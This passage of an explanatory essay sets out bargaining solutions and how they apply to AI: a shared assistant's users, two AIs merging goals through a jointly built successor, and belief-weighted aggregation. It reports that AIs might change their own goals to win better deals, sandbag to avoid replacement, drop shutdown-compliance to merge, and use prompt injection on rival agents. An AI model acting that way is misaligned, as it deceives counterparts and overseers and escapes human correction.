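The product rule can also make a party worse off when its possibilities improve. Suppose an assistant can choose any lottery over three options, worth (10, 0), (7.5, 7.5) and (0, 10) to its two users, who get nothing if they disagree. The rule picks the middle option. Now a new option worth (10, 7) becomes available. For any given payoff to the first user, the second user's best possible payoff is now at least as high as before. But the new option has a product of 70, compared with 56.25 for the old settlement, so the rule picks it and the second user's payoff drops from 7.5 to 7.

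In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved that Nash's four axioms still lead to a unique solution if monotonicity replaces independence. Monotonicity requires that if the first party's best possible result stays the same, and the second party can now get at least as much as before for each amount the first might receive, the second does not end up worse off.

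Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain without pushing the other below the disagreement point, and makes that fraction as large as possible. With the new option, each user could gain at most 10 and gets about 7.7. In the robot example, the solution is dinner with probability 10/11 and the attic with probability 1/11, which gives Ana and Ben about 0.64 each.

The two solutions differ more when one party has better prospects. Suppose Ana walks along a path ahead of Ben, with one dollar lying where she will pass first and another where he will pass first. If she leaves hers, he can pick up both. So she can get at most 1 dollar, he can get at most 2, and their total can't exceed 2. Assume both get nothing at the disagreement point. If Ana gets x and Ben gets the rest, the product of their gains is x(2 − x), which rises until x reaches her limit of 1, so Nash's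 rule gives them a dollar each. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives Ben twice as much as Ana, so she gets about 0.67 dollars and he gets about 1.33.

It seems strange that Ana should give up a third of a dollar she could have picked up, but the disagreement point may be wrong. Each of them can get a dollar without the other's help. If the disagreement point is (1, 1), there is nothing left to gain, and both solutions leave each with a dollar.

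### What a threat is worth

Suppose Ana and Ben are again dividing a single dollar, but Ben can destroy 20 dollars of Ana's money at no cost to himself, and will do so if they fail to agree. The disagreement point is now 0 for Ben and −20 for Ana. If Ben gets b dollars of the prize, Ana gets 1 − b, which is 21 − b more than she would have after a disagreement. The product of their gains is b(21 − b), which rises until b reaches 10.5, so Ben gets the whole dollar.

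Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives each person the same fraction of the most they could gain. Ben could gain at most 1 and Ana at most 21, so b = (21 − b)/21, which makes b equal to 21/22. Ana keeps between four and five cents.

A much smaller threat would have been enough under Nash's rule. If Ben can destroy D dollars, the product is b(1 + D − b), which peaks at b = (1 + D)/2, so he gets the whole prize once D reaches 1. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives him (1 + D)/(2 + D), or two thirds when D is 1. Both rules count whatever Ben refrains from destroying as part of Ana's gain from the agreement.

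Nash's 1950 model excludes such cases because it assumes that neither party can affect the other without consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the theory to situations where threats matter. Each party first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and the product rule then uses the result of those two threats as the disagreement point. Suppose the steel system could commit to burning whatever land the forest system won in a fight, without losing anything itself. The disagreement point would move from (30, 30) to (30, 0). Without any land being burned, the settlement would shift from an even split to 65 for the steel system and 35 for the forest system.

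### The CoCo value

Many games have no obvious disagreement point, because each party could do several things on its own. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, consider two-player games in which the players can make binding agreements, pay each other, and value money in proportion to the amount. For these games, the main bargaining solutions all give the same result, which Kalai and Kalai call the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value.

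Their example has two hot-dog sellers who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first seller earns 3 dollars per customer and the second earns 1 dollar. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Their daily profits, with the first seller's listed first, are:

| | Second at airport | Second at beach |
|---|---|---|
| First at airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
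| First at beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Any such game is the sum of two simpler ones. In the cooperative game, both players receive the average of their two profits. The best average is 340, with the first seller at the beach and the second at the airport. In the competitive game, each player receives half the difference between their own profit and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The first seller does better at the beach whatever the second does, so the second also goes to the beach, which limits the first seller's payoff in this game to 100. Adding the two games gives the first seller 340 + 100 = 440 and the second 340 − 100 = 240. To reach these totals, the first seller goes to the beach and earns 600, the second goes to the airport and earns 80, and the first pays the second 160.

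We can reach the same result by treating the competitive game as a pair of threats. If both sellers went to the beach, they would earn 300 and 100 dollars. Cooperation adds 280 dollars to the total, and splitting that equally gives them 440 and 240. Here the threats are also what two selfish sellers would do without any agreement, but that isn't true in general.

Without money, the CoCo value needs another way to compare the parties' gains, and the Pareto frontier can provide one. If Ben loses three units of utility for each unit Ana gains in a small move along the frontier, we can treat one of her units as worth three of his and calculate who should pay whom. At most points on the frontier, one party would owe the other a hypothetical payment. In a pure bargaining problem, the point where neither owes anything is Nash's solution. Harsanyi reached an equivalent general solution in 1963 by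 a different route. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) makes a similar connection by splitting bargaining solutions into cooperative and competitive parts. Nash's is the only solution that satisfies the paper's CoCo axiom and doesn't depend on the choice of units.

### Attempts to make threats pay less

The CoCo value rewards a player at a fixed rate for the harm they could do. Suppose Ben acquires a new way to hurt Ana. He is indifferent to using it, but she would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid it. If the talks fail, he has 0 and she has −1,000. Agreeing not to use it saves 1,000 dollars, and splitting that equally means Ana pays Ben 500. Every further dollar of possible harm earns him another 50 cents, so he has a reason to keep looking for worse things to threaten.

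Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, traces this to the axiom that an extra action never lowers a player's value. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, prove that the CoCo value is the only value that satisfies this axiom and five others. An arbitrator might want the axiom to hold because it encourages players to reveal everything they could do. But extra options can weaken a bargainer's position. When two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses, a driver whose car has no steering wheel will win against any sensible opponent. If she gets a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that she sometimes swerve. Likewise, Ana might pay a lot to someone whom an accident had locked into hurting her, but refuse to pay someone who could choose not to hurt her.

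Diffractor suggests replacing the threats with a correlated equilibrium as the fallback. This is a joint plan, possibly based on a shared random signal, in which neither party can do better by abandoning its part. The parties would share equally whatever they gain over this fallback. If the talks failed, each would want to carry out its part, whereas a party that had threatened harm only to improve its bargaining position might regret the threat. If destroying Ana's 20 dollars cost Ben even a cent, he would be better off leaving them alone, so the fallback would not include that threat.

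But if destroying the money costs Ben nothing, destroying it and leaving it alone are equally good for him, so either can be part of an equilibrium. Diffractor acknowledges that a game may have many correlated equilibria and offers no principled way to choose among them. With more than two parties, the outcome also depends on whether the others would form a team or fight among themselves.

Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value (for "random-order surplus extraction"), does without the equilibrium. Suppose only Bob can act and Alice can only pay him, and the most Bob can earn for himself is 41 dollars. Alice offers him 41 dollars and one cent to do whatever is best for the two of them together, and keeps the rest. When both can act, the rule averages over who gets to make the first such offer. A button that only destroys some of Alice's money doesn't help Bob, because it lowers what she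 could earn alone and what the two could earn together by the same amount.

One objection is that a baker would get one cent for a loaf he has already baked and could otherwise only throw away. To get more, he would have to agree a price before buying the ingredients. Bob can also still gain from a conditional threat if he can make every response go badly for Alice except the one that favours him. But his gain depends on how much that response is worth to him, and no longer grows with the harm he could do.

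Defenders of threat-based solutions reply that threats are already part of any real equilibrium. On this view, hurting people for a better bargain repels us for two reasons. We care about others, and our utility functions already include that concern. We also live under moral rules that came from earlier bargaining, and imagining unlimited threats means imagining all those agreements gone. Neither reason makes the solution wrong for parties with no such concern and no earlier agreements, such as two AI systems with unrelated goals. A reader of Diffractor's post added that agents can choose their policies, so an agent that does better by committing to drive straight if the talks fail should do so, and its opponent should expect this.

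This is a better argument about what ruthless bargainers would do than about which rule to build into a machine. A designer also has to consider how the rule will affect what the parties do beforehand, and rewarding threats encourages them to put resources into ways to hurt each other. But rules that ignore empty threats also create an incentive. If a threat counts only when its maker would want to carry it out, an agent could gain by pretending to enjoy destruction, or by changing its own goals so that it does enjoy it. Another reader suggested using whatever happens when bargaining breaks down as the baseline. That would keep the baseline realistic, but if the parties always agree, nobody observes what would have happened without an agreement.

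### Which baseline to use for the users of one AI

The users of a shared assistant may have no way to fight each other, and what each could do alone is often unclear. The designer therefore has to choose a disagreement point for them, and each obvious candidate has a drawback.

One possible disagreement point is the status quo. Because a bargain never leaves anyone worse off than the disagreement point, a single user who would lose from every possible change could block them all. Among millions of users, there is likely to be at least one such person.

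If the users are sharing a budget or computing time, each could instead start with an equal share to spend as they like. But when every user already has a project that suits them perfectly, they may all prefer their own share to any joint plan, which leaves nothing to bargain over. If they started with nothing, they would reach compromises, but many would prefer their equal share.

A third possibility is to start from what each user could expect if the AI carried out the favourite option of a randomly chosen user. For Ana and Ben, this is a coin toss between the fence and the attic, worth 0.5 to each. Dinner would raise Ana's utility by 0.2 and Ben's by only 0.1, so Nash's rule gives Ben's favourite, the attic, a chance of about 2 per cent and dinner about 98 per cent. The random choice is strategy-proof on its own, but once the users bargain from it, the settlement depends on the utilities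 they report, so they can again gain by exaggerating.

Changing the baseline can also reverse the decision. Suppose one user cares about suffering everywhere, in proportion to how much there is, and another cares mostly about their own town. They must choose between two policies, and the designer can measure gains from either the status quo or the worst possible outcome. The worst outcome is 10,000 units below the status quo for the first user but only 2 units below for the second.

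| Baseline | Gains from policy A | Product | Gains from policy B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 2 and 10 | 20 | 4 and 6 | **24** |
| Worst possible outcome | 10,002 and 12 | **120,024** | 10,004 and 8 | 80,032 |

Neither user's preferences between the two policies have changed, but the product rule responds to proportional differences. The first user's gain from B is twice their gain from A when measured from the status quo, but only 0.02 per cent larger when measured from the worst outcome. The second user's preference for A determines the choice from that second baseline, because the first user has much more to fear from the worst outcome.

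## How two AI systems could merge their goals

Even if the steel and forest systems agree to split the valley evenly, neither can be sure that the other will keep the deal. Bargaining settles which outcome the parties aim for, but they also need enforcement to prevent cheating afterwards. People rely on courts, police and reputation. Two AI systems might instead build a new AI together and let it take over from both of them.

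### Trading or merging

*trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), by the computer engineer Wei Dai, compares cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two companies. Companies that trade have to negotiate and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side hides things from the other. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates another, because managers and staff pursue their own interests. Two AIs could avoid that problem too, by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions and giving it all their information and assets.

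After agreeing on the weights, the two AIs might build the successor where both can watch, so each can check that the successor runs the agreed code. They could then hand over their resources to it in instalments, so that neither gains much by backing out halfway, and shut down when they have nothing left. Dai thought it would be much easier to check a new machine during its construction than to prove what code an existing AI is running, since an existing AI could send its rival a fake copy of its code.

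If this works for two AIs, Dai suggested, a whole society of them might merge into one. AIs that can't build a successor but can rewrite themselves could all adopt the same combined utility function. They might need a trusted third party to check that everyone had done so. In that case, the process could stop when only two groups were left, because there would be no outsider to check them.

### Paperclips and staples

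Within two months, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) presented a case where this fails. One AI wants at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe turned into paperclips, and another wants at least 60 per cent turned into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or split the universe equally.

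Suppose each AI system has a 0.30 chance of success if they fight. After a merger, their successor would have a 0.90 chance of reaching the paperclip goal if it pursued that, or a 0.88 chance of reaching the staple goal if it pursued that instead.

| | Paperclip AI | Staple AI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Successor makes paperclips | 0.90 | 0 | **0.90** |
| Successor makes staples | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
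| Fair coin decides | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.89 |

A successor that maximises the equal-weight sum makes only paperclips. The staple AI would have no chance of getting staples, so it refuses to merge. Other weights don't help. If the paperclip AI's share of the weight is above about 0.494, the successor makes only paperclips, and if it is below that, only staples, so either way one of the two AIs would rather fight.

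A fair coin toss solves the problem, because 0.45 and 0.44 are both better than 0.30. Both AIs would also accept a biased coin, as long as it comes up paperclips between 33.3 and 65.9 per cent of the time. Under Nash's product rule, it would come up paperclips 49.6 per cent of the time.

But no successor that obeys the VNM axioms can strictly prefer the coin toss, because a lottery's expected utility is never higher than the utility of its best possible result. With a weight of exactly 0.88/1.78 (about 0.494), the successor would be indifferent between paperclips, staples and any coin toss between them, so it might toss a coin. A slight change in either chance would end that indifference. If the successor found that its chance with staples was actually 0.89, it would make staples for certain.

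The example also depends on the AIs knowing each goal's odds of success before they merge. Suppose they know only that one goal will have a 0.90 chance of success and the other 0.88, and that each goal is equally likely to be the easier one. A successor that weights the goals equally will pursue whichever turns out easier, so each AI has a 0.45 chance of getting its goal. This is slightly better than the 0.445 chance each would have if a coin flip decided which goal to pursue.

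The coin toss is needed here partly because the AIs' goals are all-or-nothing. If each AI's utility were instead the square root of its share of the universe, a successor that weighted their utilities equally would split the universe evenly. Each AI would get a utility of about 0.71, compared with an expected 0.5 from tossing a coin for the whole universe. The coin is needed when the Pareto frontier without lotteries curves inward, as it does with all-or-nothing goals, or when it is flat, as in the valley.

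### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

The economist Peter Diamond had used a similar case against Harsanyi's theorem in 1967. Segal's *Randomization and Fairness* presents it with one kidney and two patients, each of whom has a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. Giving it to either patient produces a total of 1. Tossing a coin gives each patient an expected utility of 0.5, which also adds up to 1, so a planner who adds utilities sees no advantage in the toss. Diamond thought the toss was plainly better because it gives both patients a chance.

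Harsanyi replied that a lottery doesn't make the allocation any more equal, since one patient still ends up without a kidney. He also said that planners who think a coin makes the decision easier on them are fooling themselves, because nobody has to obey the coin. In 1975 he added that people who act on behalf of others should, if anything, meet higher standards of rationality than they do in private life. Sen answered that a higher standard need not include the independence axiom. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023), which recounts this exchange, sides with Sen because Harsanyi's condition doesn't allow society to be more cautious about risk than its members are.

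Even a mild concern for fairness conflicts with independence. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2010) gives an example in which someone is dividing money with another person and would rather have 8 for himself and 5 for the other than 7 each. Suppose a coin flip gives him 1,000 and the other person nothing on heads, and he chooses between the same two splits for tails. He may now prefer 7 each, to make up for the other person getting nothing on heads. Independence rules this out because the heads outcome is the same whichever split he chooses, so it shouldn't affect his choice.

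Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, defends the VNM axioms for an arbitrator who has to give an indivisible item to one of two people. The axioms are compatible with several reasons for tossing a coin. People may value being treated alike, so a public toss can have value to them beyond its result. A coin is also an obvious way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. But Peitler sees no good reason for an unbiased arbitrator to toss a coin in secret rather than decide directly. Peitler also notes that the American Arbitration Association reports deciding clearly for one party in over 94.5 per cent of cases.

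None of this would persuade the staple AI, which insists on the toss because the toss gives it 0.44 rather than 0.30. It doesn't care about procedures, and there is no tie to break and no arbitrator. Harsanyi could reject the moral judgement behind Diamond's objection, but Dai's example requires only that each party be free to refuse.

Peitler's own bargaining rule does allow the toss, but for a different reason. It considers only settlements that leave nobody below the disagreement point, which excludes making paperclips for certain. It then scales each party's gains from 0 to 1 and adds them. Every coin that both AIs would accept gets the same total, so an arbitrator following the rule could toss any of them. The arbitrator would still not prefer a toss to making paperclips for certain, but the rule has already excluded the paperclips.

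### Tossing the coin before building the successor

The usual fix is to toss the coin first and then build a successor with the winning goal. More generally, the AIs can bargain over a probability distribution over weights and then draw one set of weights from it. In this example, any distribution that gives the paperclip AI a weight above 0.494 half the time has the same effect as a fair coin. When the Pareto frontier is curved, as with the square-root utilities, the distribution can put all its probability on a single set of weights, so the AIs don't need a coin.

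Drawing the weights is better than choosing a single goal if that goal may later prove unreachable. Suppose the coin toss favours paperclips, but the successor discovers that it cannot achieve that goal. If it has weights of 0.9 for paperclips and 0.1 for staples, it will switch to staples, whereas a successor built only for paperclips would have no reason to switch.

The successor obeys the VNM axioms, so one can still predict that mergers will produce machines that maximise expected utility. But as a group, the two original AIs prefer the toss to either of its results, which violates the axioms. Dai concluded that standard decision theory was made for individuals, and that AIs that represent groups need a broader idea of rationality.

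Larry Epstein and Segal proposed one in 1994. They kept the other VNM axioms and the Pareto condition, but replaced independence with a weaker requirement that when a biased coin decides between two equally good options, it makes no difference which option goes with which side. The formula for ranking the group's options can then include products of utilities, for example u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂. With this formula, paperclips score 0.90, staples 0.88 and the fair coin about 1.09. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) instead models a planner whose choices are random, and argues that this also suits groups with majority cycles, like the family choosing a holiday.

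A successor using Epstein and Segal's formula would toss the coin on its own, but it might not accept the result. If the coin comes up paperclips, making them is worth 0.90 and tossing again is worth 1.09. Unless the successor treats the first toss as binding, it will keep tossing and never make anything. An ordinary weighted-sum successor built after the toss doesn't have this problem.

Whichever of the original AIs loses the toss will start a war if it still can, because a 0.30 chance is better than nothing. Both would then be back at 0.30, and the toss would have gained them nothing. The AIs therefore have to give up control of their resources before the toss and agree on a coin that neither can rig.

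### What the two AIs must know about each other

The proposal assumes that each AI's goals are a formula that someone can copy out and multiply by a weight. Today's leading systems are neural networks, and whatever goals they have may be mixed up with everything else they have learned. An AI might still isolate the part of its network that evaluates outcomes. Two AIs could then train a successor on a weighted average of their evaluations. If some AIs can do this and others can't, the first group could gain an advantage by merging. But this method works only if a network can keep its goals separate from its knowledge without becoming much less capable.

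Watching the successor being built also wouldn't tell the AIs what goals each of them had before the talks began, only what goals the successor has. An AI could therefore change its own goals to get a better deal, and an honest inspection of the successor wouldn't detect it. To prevent this, the AIs would have to reconstruct each other's earlier goals, perhaps from training records, while each had a reason to mislead the other.

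Hidden strength can prevent a deal even when both AIs know each other's goals. Suppose the paperclip AI has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning a war from 0.30 to 0.60 and lowers the staple AI's from 0.30 to 0.10. The paperclip AI will now accept only a coin that comes up paperclips at least 66.7 per cent of the time. If the staple AI knew about the weapon, it would agree to anything up to 88.6 per cent. But it still believes its chance is 0.30, so it refuses to go above 65.9 per cent, and they fight. The paperclip AI can't convince the staple AI by saying it is stronger, because an AI without a weapon would say the same. If it shows the weapon, the staple AI may find a defence.

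They could agree on an inspection in advance, with the staple AI committing to accept worse odds on the coin if the weapon turns out to be real. But admitting to having a secret already reveals some information. Both also have to trust the inspector not to leak what it learns, and be sure that neither side can break its promise. Guaranteeing those promises may require them to hand over their resources first, in which case they would need to be partly merged before they could bargain.

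*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this kind of bargaining model to conflict between AI and humans. It argues that information failures are especially likely in such a conflict because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. Two AIs might understand each other better than humans understand either. But even if an AI is better at detecting deception, its rival may also be better at deceiving.

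The ability to make binding promises can also make matters worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, considers AIs that can deploy subagents that must follow instructions others can audit. Such an AI could promise to cooperate if and only if the other made the same promise, but it could also bind itself to a demand. If the paperclip AI commits to accepting only a coin that favours paperclips 60 per cent of the time, and the staple AI commits to accepting only one that favours staples as often, neither can accept the other's offer, although both would have accepted a fair coin.

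### Whether AIs will coordinate cheaply

Dai nevertheless expects AIs to coordinate much more easily and on a much larger scale than humans do, and in 2019 drew two conclusions from this in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. The first is that AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. This undercuts the economist Robin Hanson's hope that humans could live on their savings among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace with the same laws that protected human property. The second is that a safety method may put an AI at a disadvantage if it stops the AI from merging. For instance, an AI that allows humans to shut it down or change it seems unable to merge with one that doesn't, so competition would push developers to drop the feature.

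Sceptics doubt that AIs will coordinate so easily. Software can copy itself and hide, so it may be harder to punish than a person. AIs may also differ from each other far more than people do, which would make it harder for them to predict each other. To coordinate well, parties with shared values must also know that they share them and that the others are willing to act on them. If AIs' ability to coordinate improves gradually, people would see limited forms of merging first and have some time to respond.

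Dai's broader argument doesn't depend on utility functions. Developers can explore many more kinds of mind than biological evolution did, and some of those minds should be much better at coordinating than humans. Since coordination is a competitive advantage, developers will look for minds that are good at it. This is a reason to expect better coordination eventually, but not by any particular date or through merging in particular.

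The two AIs might also distrust their shared successor. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, a leading American AI makes a deal with a Chinese rival. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, finds this implausible because the two are so unequal in power and would have trouble negotiating. He also expects advanced AIs to worry that their direct successors won't share their goals, and perhaps to underperform on purpose to avoid being replaced. An AI that can't reliably pass on its own goals has even less reason to trust a successor that is supposed to combine them with a rival's.

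AIs could also enforce a deal without combining their goals. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a treaty-enforcing AI called Consensus-1 stops one AI from using more than 25 per cent of the resources in space and another from using more than 50 per cent. These limits would suit AIs that value resources in proportion to the amount they get, like the steel and forest systems. The paperclip and staple AIs would reject them, because neither could reach 60 per cent.

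### Averaged models and negotiating agents

The closest existing technique to merging two AIs is averaging their parameters, the numbers that a neural network adjusts during training. In *Rewarded soups* (2023), Alexandre Ramé and colleagues trained several copies of one pretrained model, each on a different reward, a score for some desired quality of its output. They then averaged the copies' parameters. By changing how much each copy counted, they could gradually shift the averaged model from one reward towards another. In tasks such as summarising text and captioning images, the averaged models performed nearly as well as models trained on a weighted sum of the rewards.

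Averaging two networks is not the same as averaging their utility functions, even though this looks like Harsanyi's formula. If a toy network has two parameters, a and b, and outputs a² + b², the settings (2, 0) and (0, 2) both produce 4, but their average, (1, 1), produces 2. Averaging works in *Rewarded soups* because the copies share a starting point and stay close enough during training that this mismatch does little damage. Two rival AIs with different designs would not share a starting point. The researchers also chose the averaging weights, so the models could not bargain or refuse.

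Experiments with negotiating agents have the opposite limitation, because the agents bargain but don't merge. In 2025, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran an international competition in which people wrote instructions for language-model agents, which then negotiated with each other more than 100,000 times in several scenarios. Warm agents tended to do better overall, and dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some agents used prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into a message to manipulate the other model. A successful bargain between such agents therefore doesn't necessarily reflect what their principals want or what they could have done without a deal.

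Microsoft researchers tested a whole market in *Magentic Marketplace*, also from 2025, with 100 agents acting for customers and 300 acting for businesses. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. In Anthropic's Project Deal, from 2026, agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, each with a $100 budget. The agents made 186 deals, worth more than $4,000 in total. Employees represented by a weaker model got worse deals but didn't seem to notice.

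In all three experiments, the agents worked for separate principals and kept separate goals, which came from written instructions that someone could quickly change. They agreed on prices and terms, and people or the trading platform enforced the deals. No agent verified another's code, gave up control of its resources or helped build a successor.

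## What changes when the parties disagree about facts

The paperclip and staple AIs wanted different things, but they agreed on each goal's chance of success. Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the same events, but two nations that build an AI together may disagree about those probabilities. In 2017 Critch showed that when they do, fixed weights can leave both parties with a worse deal than they could have had. To avoid this, the machine has to give more weight over time to whichever party better predicted what it observes.

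### The cake bet

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will find a cake and either cut it in half or give all of it to one of them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the cake will look red to the robot's camera and a 10 per cent chance that it will look green, while Bob believes the reverse. Each knows what the other thinks but hasn't changed their mind.

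If the robot always halves the cake, Alice and Bob each get a share they value at 20. They could instead tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if it sees red and to Bob if it sees green. Alice is 90% sure it will see red and values the whole cake at 30, so she values this bet at 0.9 × 30 = 27. Bob is just as sure of green, so he values it at 27 too, and both prefer it to an even split.

A robot with fixed weights won't carry out the bet. Suppose Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, and the robot looks at the cake before choosing the action with the highest weighted sum. Giving the cake to Alice scores 30r, halving it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r). Alice gets the whole cake if r is above 2/3, Bob gets it if r is below 1/3, and otherwise they get half each. The tint doesn't affect these scores. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two actions tie, and the robot could use the tint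 to choose between them. But the tie is always between halving the cake and giving it all to one person, so the other person can still expect at most 20.

### Critch's rule and the fictitious coin

Under Critch's rule, a machine that has observed o chooses the action a with the highest value of

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁(u₁ | o, a) + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂(u₂ | o, a).

The w's are the parties' starting weights. P₁(o) is the probability the first party assigned to everything the machine has observed so far, given what the machine did. E₁(u₁ | o, a) is the utility the first party would now expect from action a, by its own beliefs. The second party's terms are defined the same way. A policy is Pareto-optimal, as the parties judge it before the machine starts, if and only if, for some pair of starting weights, it follows this rule at every step.

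With equal starting weights, a red tint gives Alice a multiplier of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob one of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice has 90 per cent of the total weight, above the two thirds she needs, so she gets the cake. The robot would carry out the same bet if Alice's starting weight were anywhere between about 0.18 and 0.82.

Small differences in accuracy can produce a large difference in weight over many observations. If Alice gave a probability of 60 per cent to each of ten independent observations and Bob gave each 40 per cent, her share of the weight would grow from 50 per cent to about 98 per cent. If they had given the same probabilities, their shares would not have changed, and the rule would be Harsanyi's weighted sum.

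The proof starts with the choice of policy, before the machine has observed anything. The machine can choose between policies at random, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises w₁E₁(u₁) + w₂E₂(u₂) for some weights, as in the case of the assistant's two users.

The weighted sum above equals a policy's expected utility when an imaginary hidden coin determines whose beliefs about the world are true and whose utility function counts. The coin lands heads, for Alice, with probability w₁, and otherwise lands tails, for Bob. A Pareto-optimal machine therefore acts like a single agent that maximizes expected utility without seeing the coin. Such an agent treats whatever it observes as evidence about the coin. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads after observing o is proportional to w₁P₁(o), which is Alice's multiplier in the formula.

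The coin links a claim about how the world works to a claim about what is worth pursuing, although Alice's values don't become more correct when her camera forecast turns out to be right. Critch acknowledges that philosophers often regard such a link as a mistake. He also suggests that the link might explain why many people feel they can answer moral questions by observing the world. Someone whose mind was in effect a compromise between several outlooks might experience a shift in the weights on those outlooks as a moral discovery.

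### A robot on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) gave a shorter proof and built a simple agent that follows the rule. The agent moved around a grid that represented a frozen lake. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20 per cent chance of sending the agent to the wrong square.

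When the ice was not slippery, the agent set off towards goal 2. Each successful move reduced the second principal's weight by a fifth relative to the first's, so after eight successes the ratio between them had fallen to about a sixth of its original value. The agent then turned and headed for goal 1. On slippery ice, the agent's first move failed. The first principal had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. Later successes cannot raise a weight of zero, so a party that is completely certain of something risks losing all its influence permanently after one observation that contradicts it.

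Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing principal expected at each step by running 100 simulations from that step under the principal's own beliefs. On the firm ice, the second principal's expectations stayed high until the agent turned and then dropped sharply. A principal in that position may want to end the cooperation, so the parties would have to give up control before they know who has won, as with the coin toss between paperclips and staples.

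The agent plans from two sets of beliefs that it has from the start, as one referee pointed out in the reviews that the conference published with the paper (NeurIPS, 2018). Despite its name, it doesn't learn by trial and error.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Alice and Bob both like the cake bet only because they disagree. If they gave red the same probability p, the bet would be worth 30p to Alice and 30(1 − p) to Bob. These values add up to 30 for any p, while the values of the even split add up to 40.

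| | Worth to Alice, by her beliefs | Worth to Bob, by his beliefs | Total under any shared belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the tint | **27** | **27** | 30 |
| Even split | 20 | 20 | **40** |

The totals are valid only if a unit of utility means the same for Alice and Bob, but the problem remains without that assumption. The bet is better than an even split for Alice only if the probability of red is above two thirds, and for Bob only if it is below one third.

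Mongin (2015) calls unanimity spurious when people agree on what to do but for conflicting reasons (*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997). In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end their old way of life, which they would welcome. The rest value that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience.

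Mongin argues that an organisation deciding whether to pay for the bridge shouldn't treat this agreement as a reason to build it. An observer who ranks options on other people's behalf has only their reasons to go on, and here those reasons conflict. The conflict doesn't settle the matter, so the observer doesn't have to oppose the bridge either.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give a starker case. Two gentlemen have agreed to a duel that only one will survive. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling it off and −5 to losing, so he wants to fight only if he puts his chance of winning above five in six. Each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win, so both want the duel. If they shared any one belief about who would win, their expected utilities from the duel would add up to −4, compared with 0 for calling it off.

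People can also agree on an aggregation rule for incompatible reasons. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment agree to decide it by a two-thirds majority because each side believes that more than two thirds of the voters agree with it.

### Combining beliefs and values separately

One way to avoid spurious agreements is to combine the group's beliefs into one set and its values into another, and then choose whatever maximises expected utility. If we average Alice's and Bob's beliefs, red has a probability of 50 per cent. If we also average their utilities, the bet is worth 15 and the even split 20. The robot would then split the cake evenly, although both its owners prefer the bet. In 1968 Howard Raiffa described the same kind of conflict among panels of experts, and thought that averaging gave the right answer.

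Methods other than averaging also have this problem. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered every procedure in which the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and the group's values depend only on its members' values. If such a procedure also respects unanimous beliefs and always produces Pareto-optimal decisions, the group's beliefs must be those of one member.

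Mongin proved a related result without assuming that the group combines beliefs and values separately. He used Leonard Savage's axioms, which extend the VNM axioms to people who have their own probabilities. If the group obeys these axioms and follows every unanimous strict preference, then under some technical conditions it has to copy either its probabilities or its utility function from a single member. Such a group can't satisfy a stronger Pareto condition that also covers cases where some members are indifferent.

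Allowing people to be unsure of their probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, considers people who find some probability distributions more plausible than others. Suppose each of them cares about something that matters to nobody else. Even when their beliefs are very similar, a planner who follows every unanimous preference must ignore somebody, unless there is one distribution that they all find most plausible.

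Critch's machine can respect every member's preferences because it doesn't separate beliefs from values. It uses Alice's beliefs to judge what is good for Alice and Bob's to judge what is good for Bob, and it gradually gives more weight to the values of whoever better predicts what it observes. Forecasting skill therefore gives a party influence over unrelated questions of value. If the machine mostly observes the weather and Alice is the better forecaster, her preferences about the fence and the attic will also count for more over time.

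### Which agreements a machine should honour

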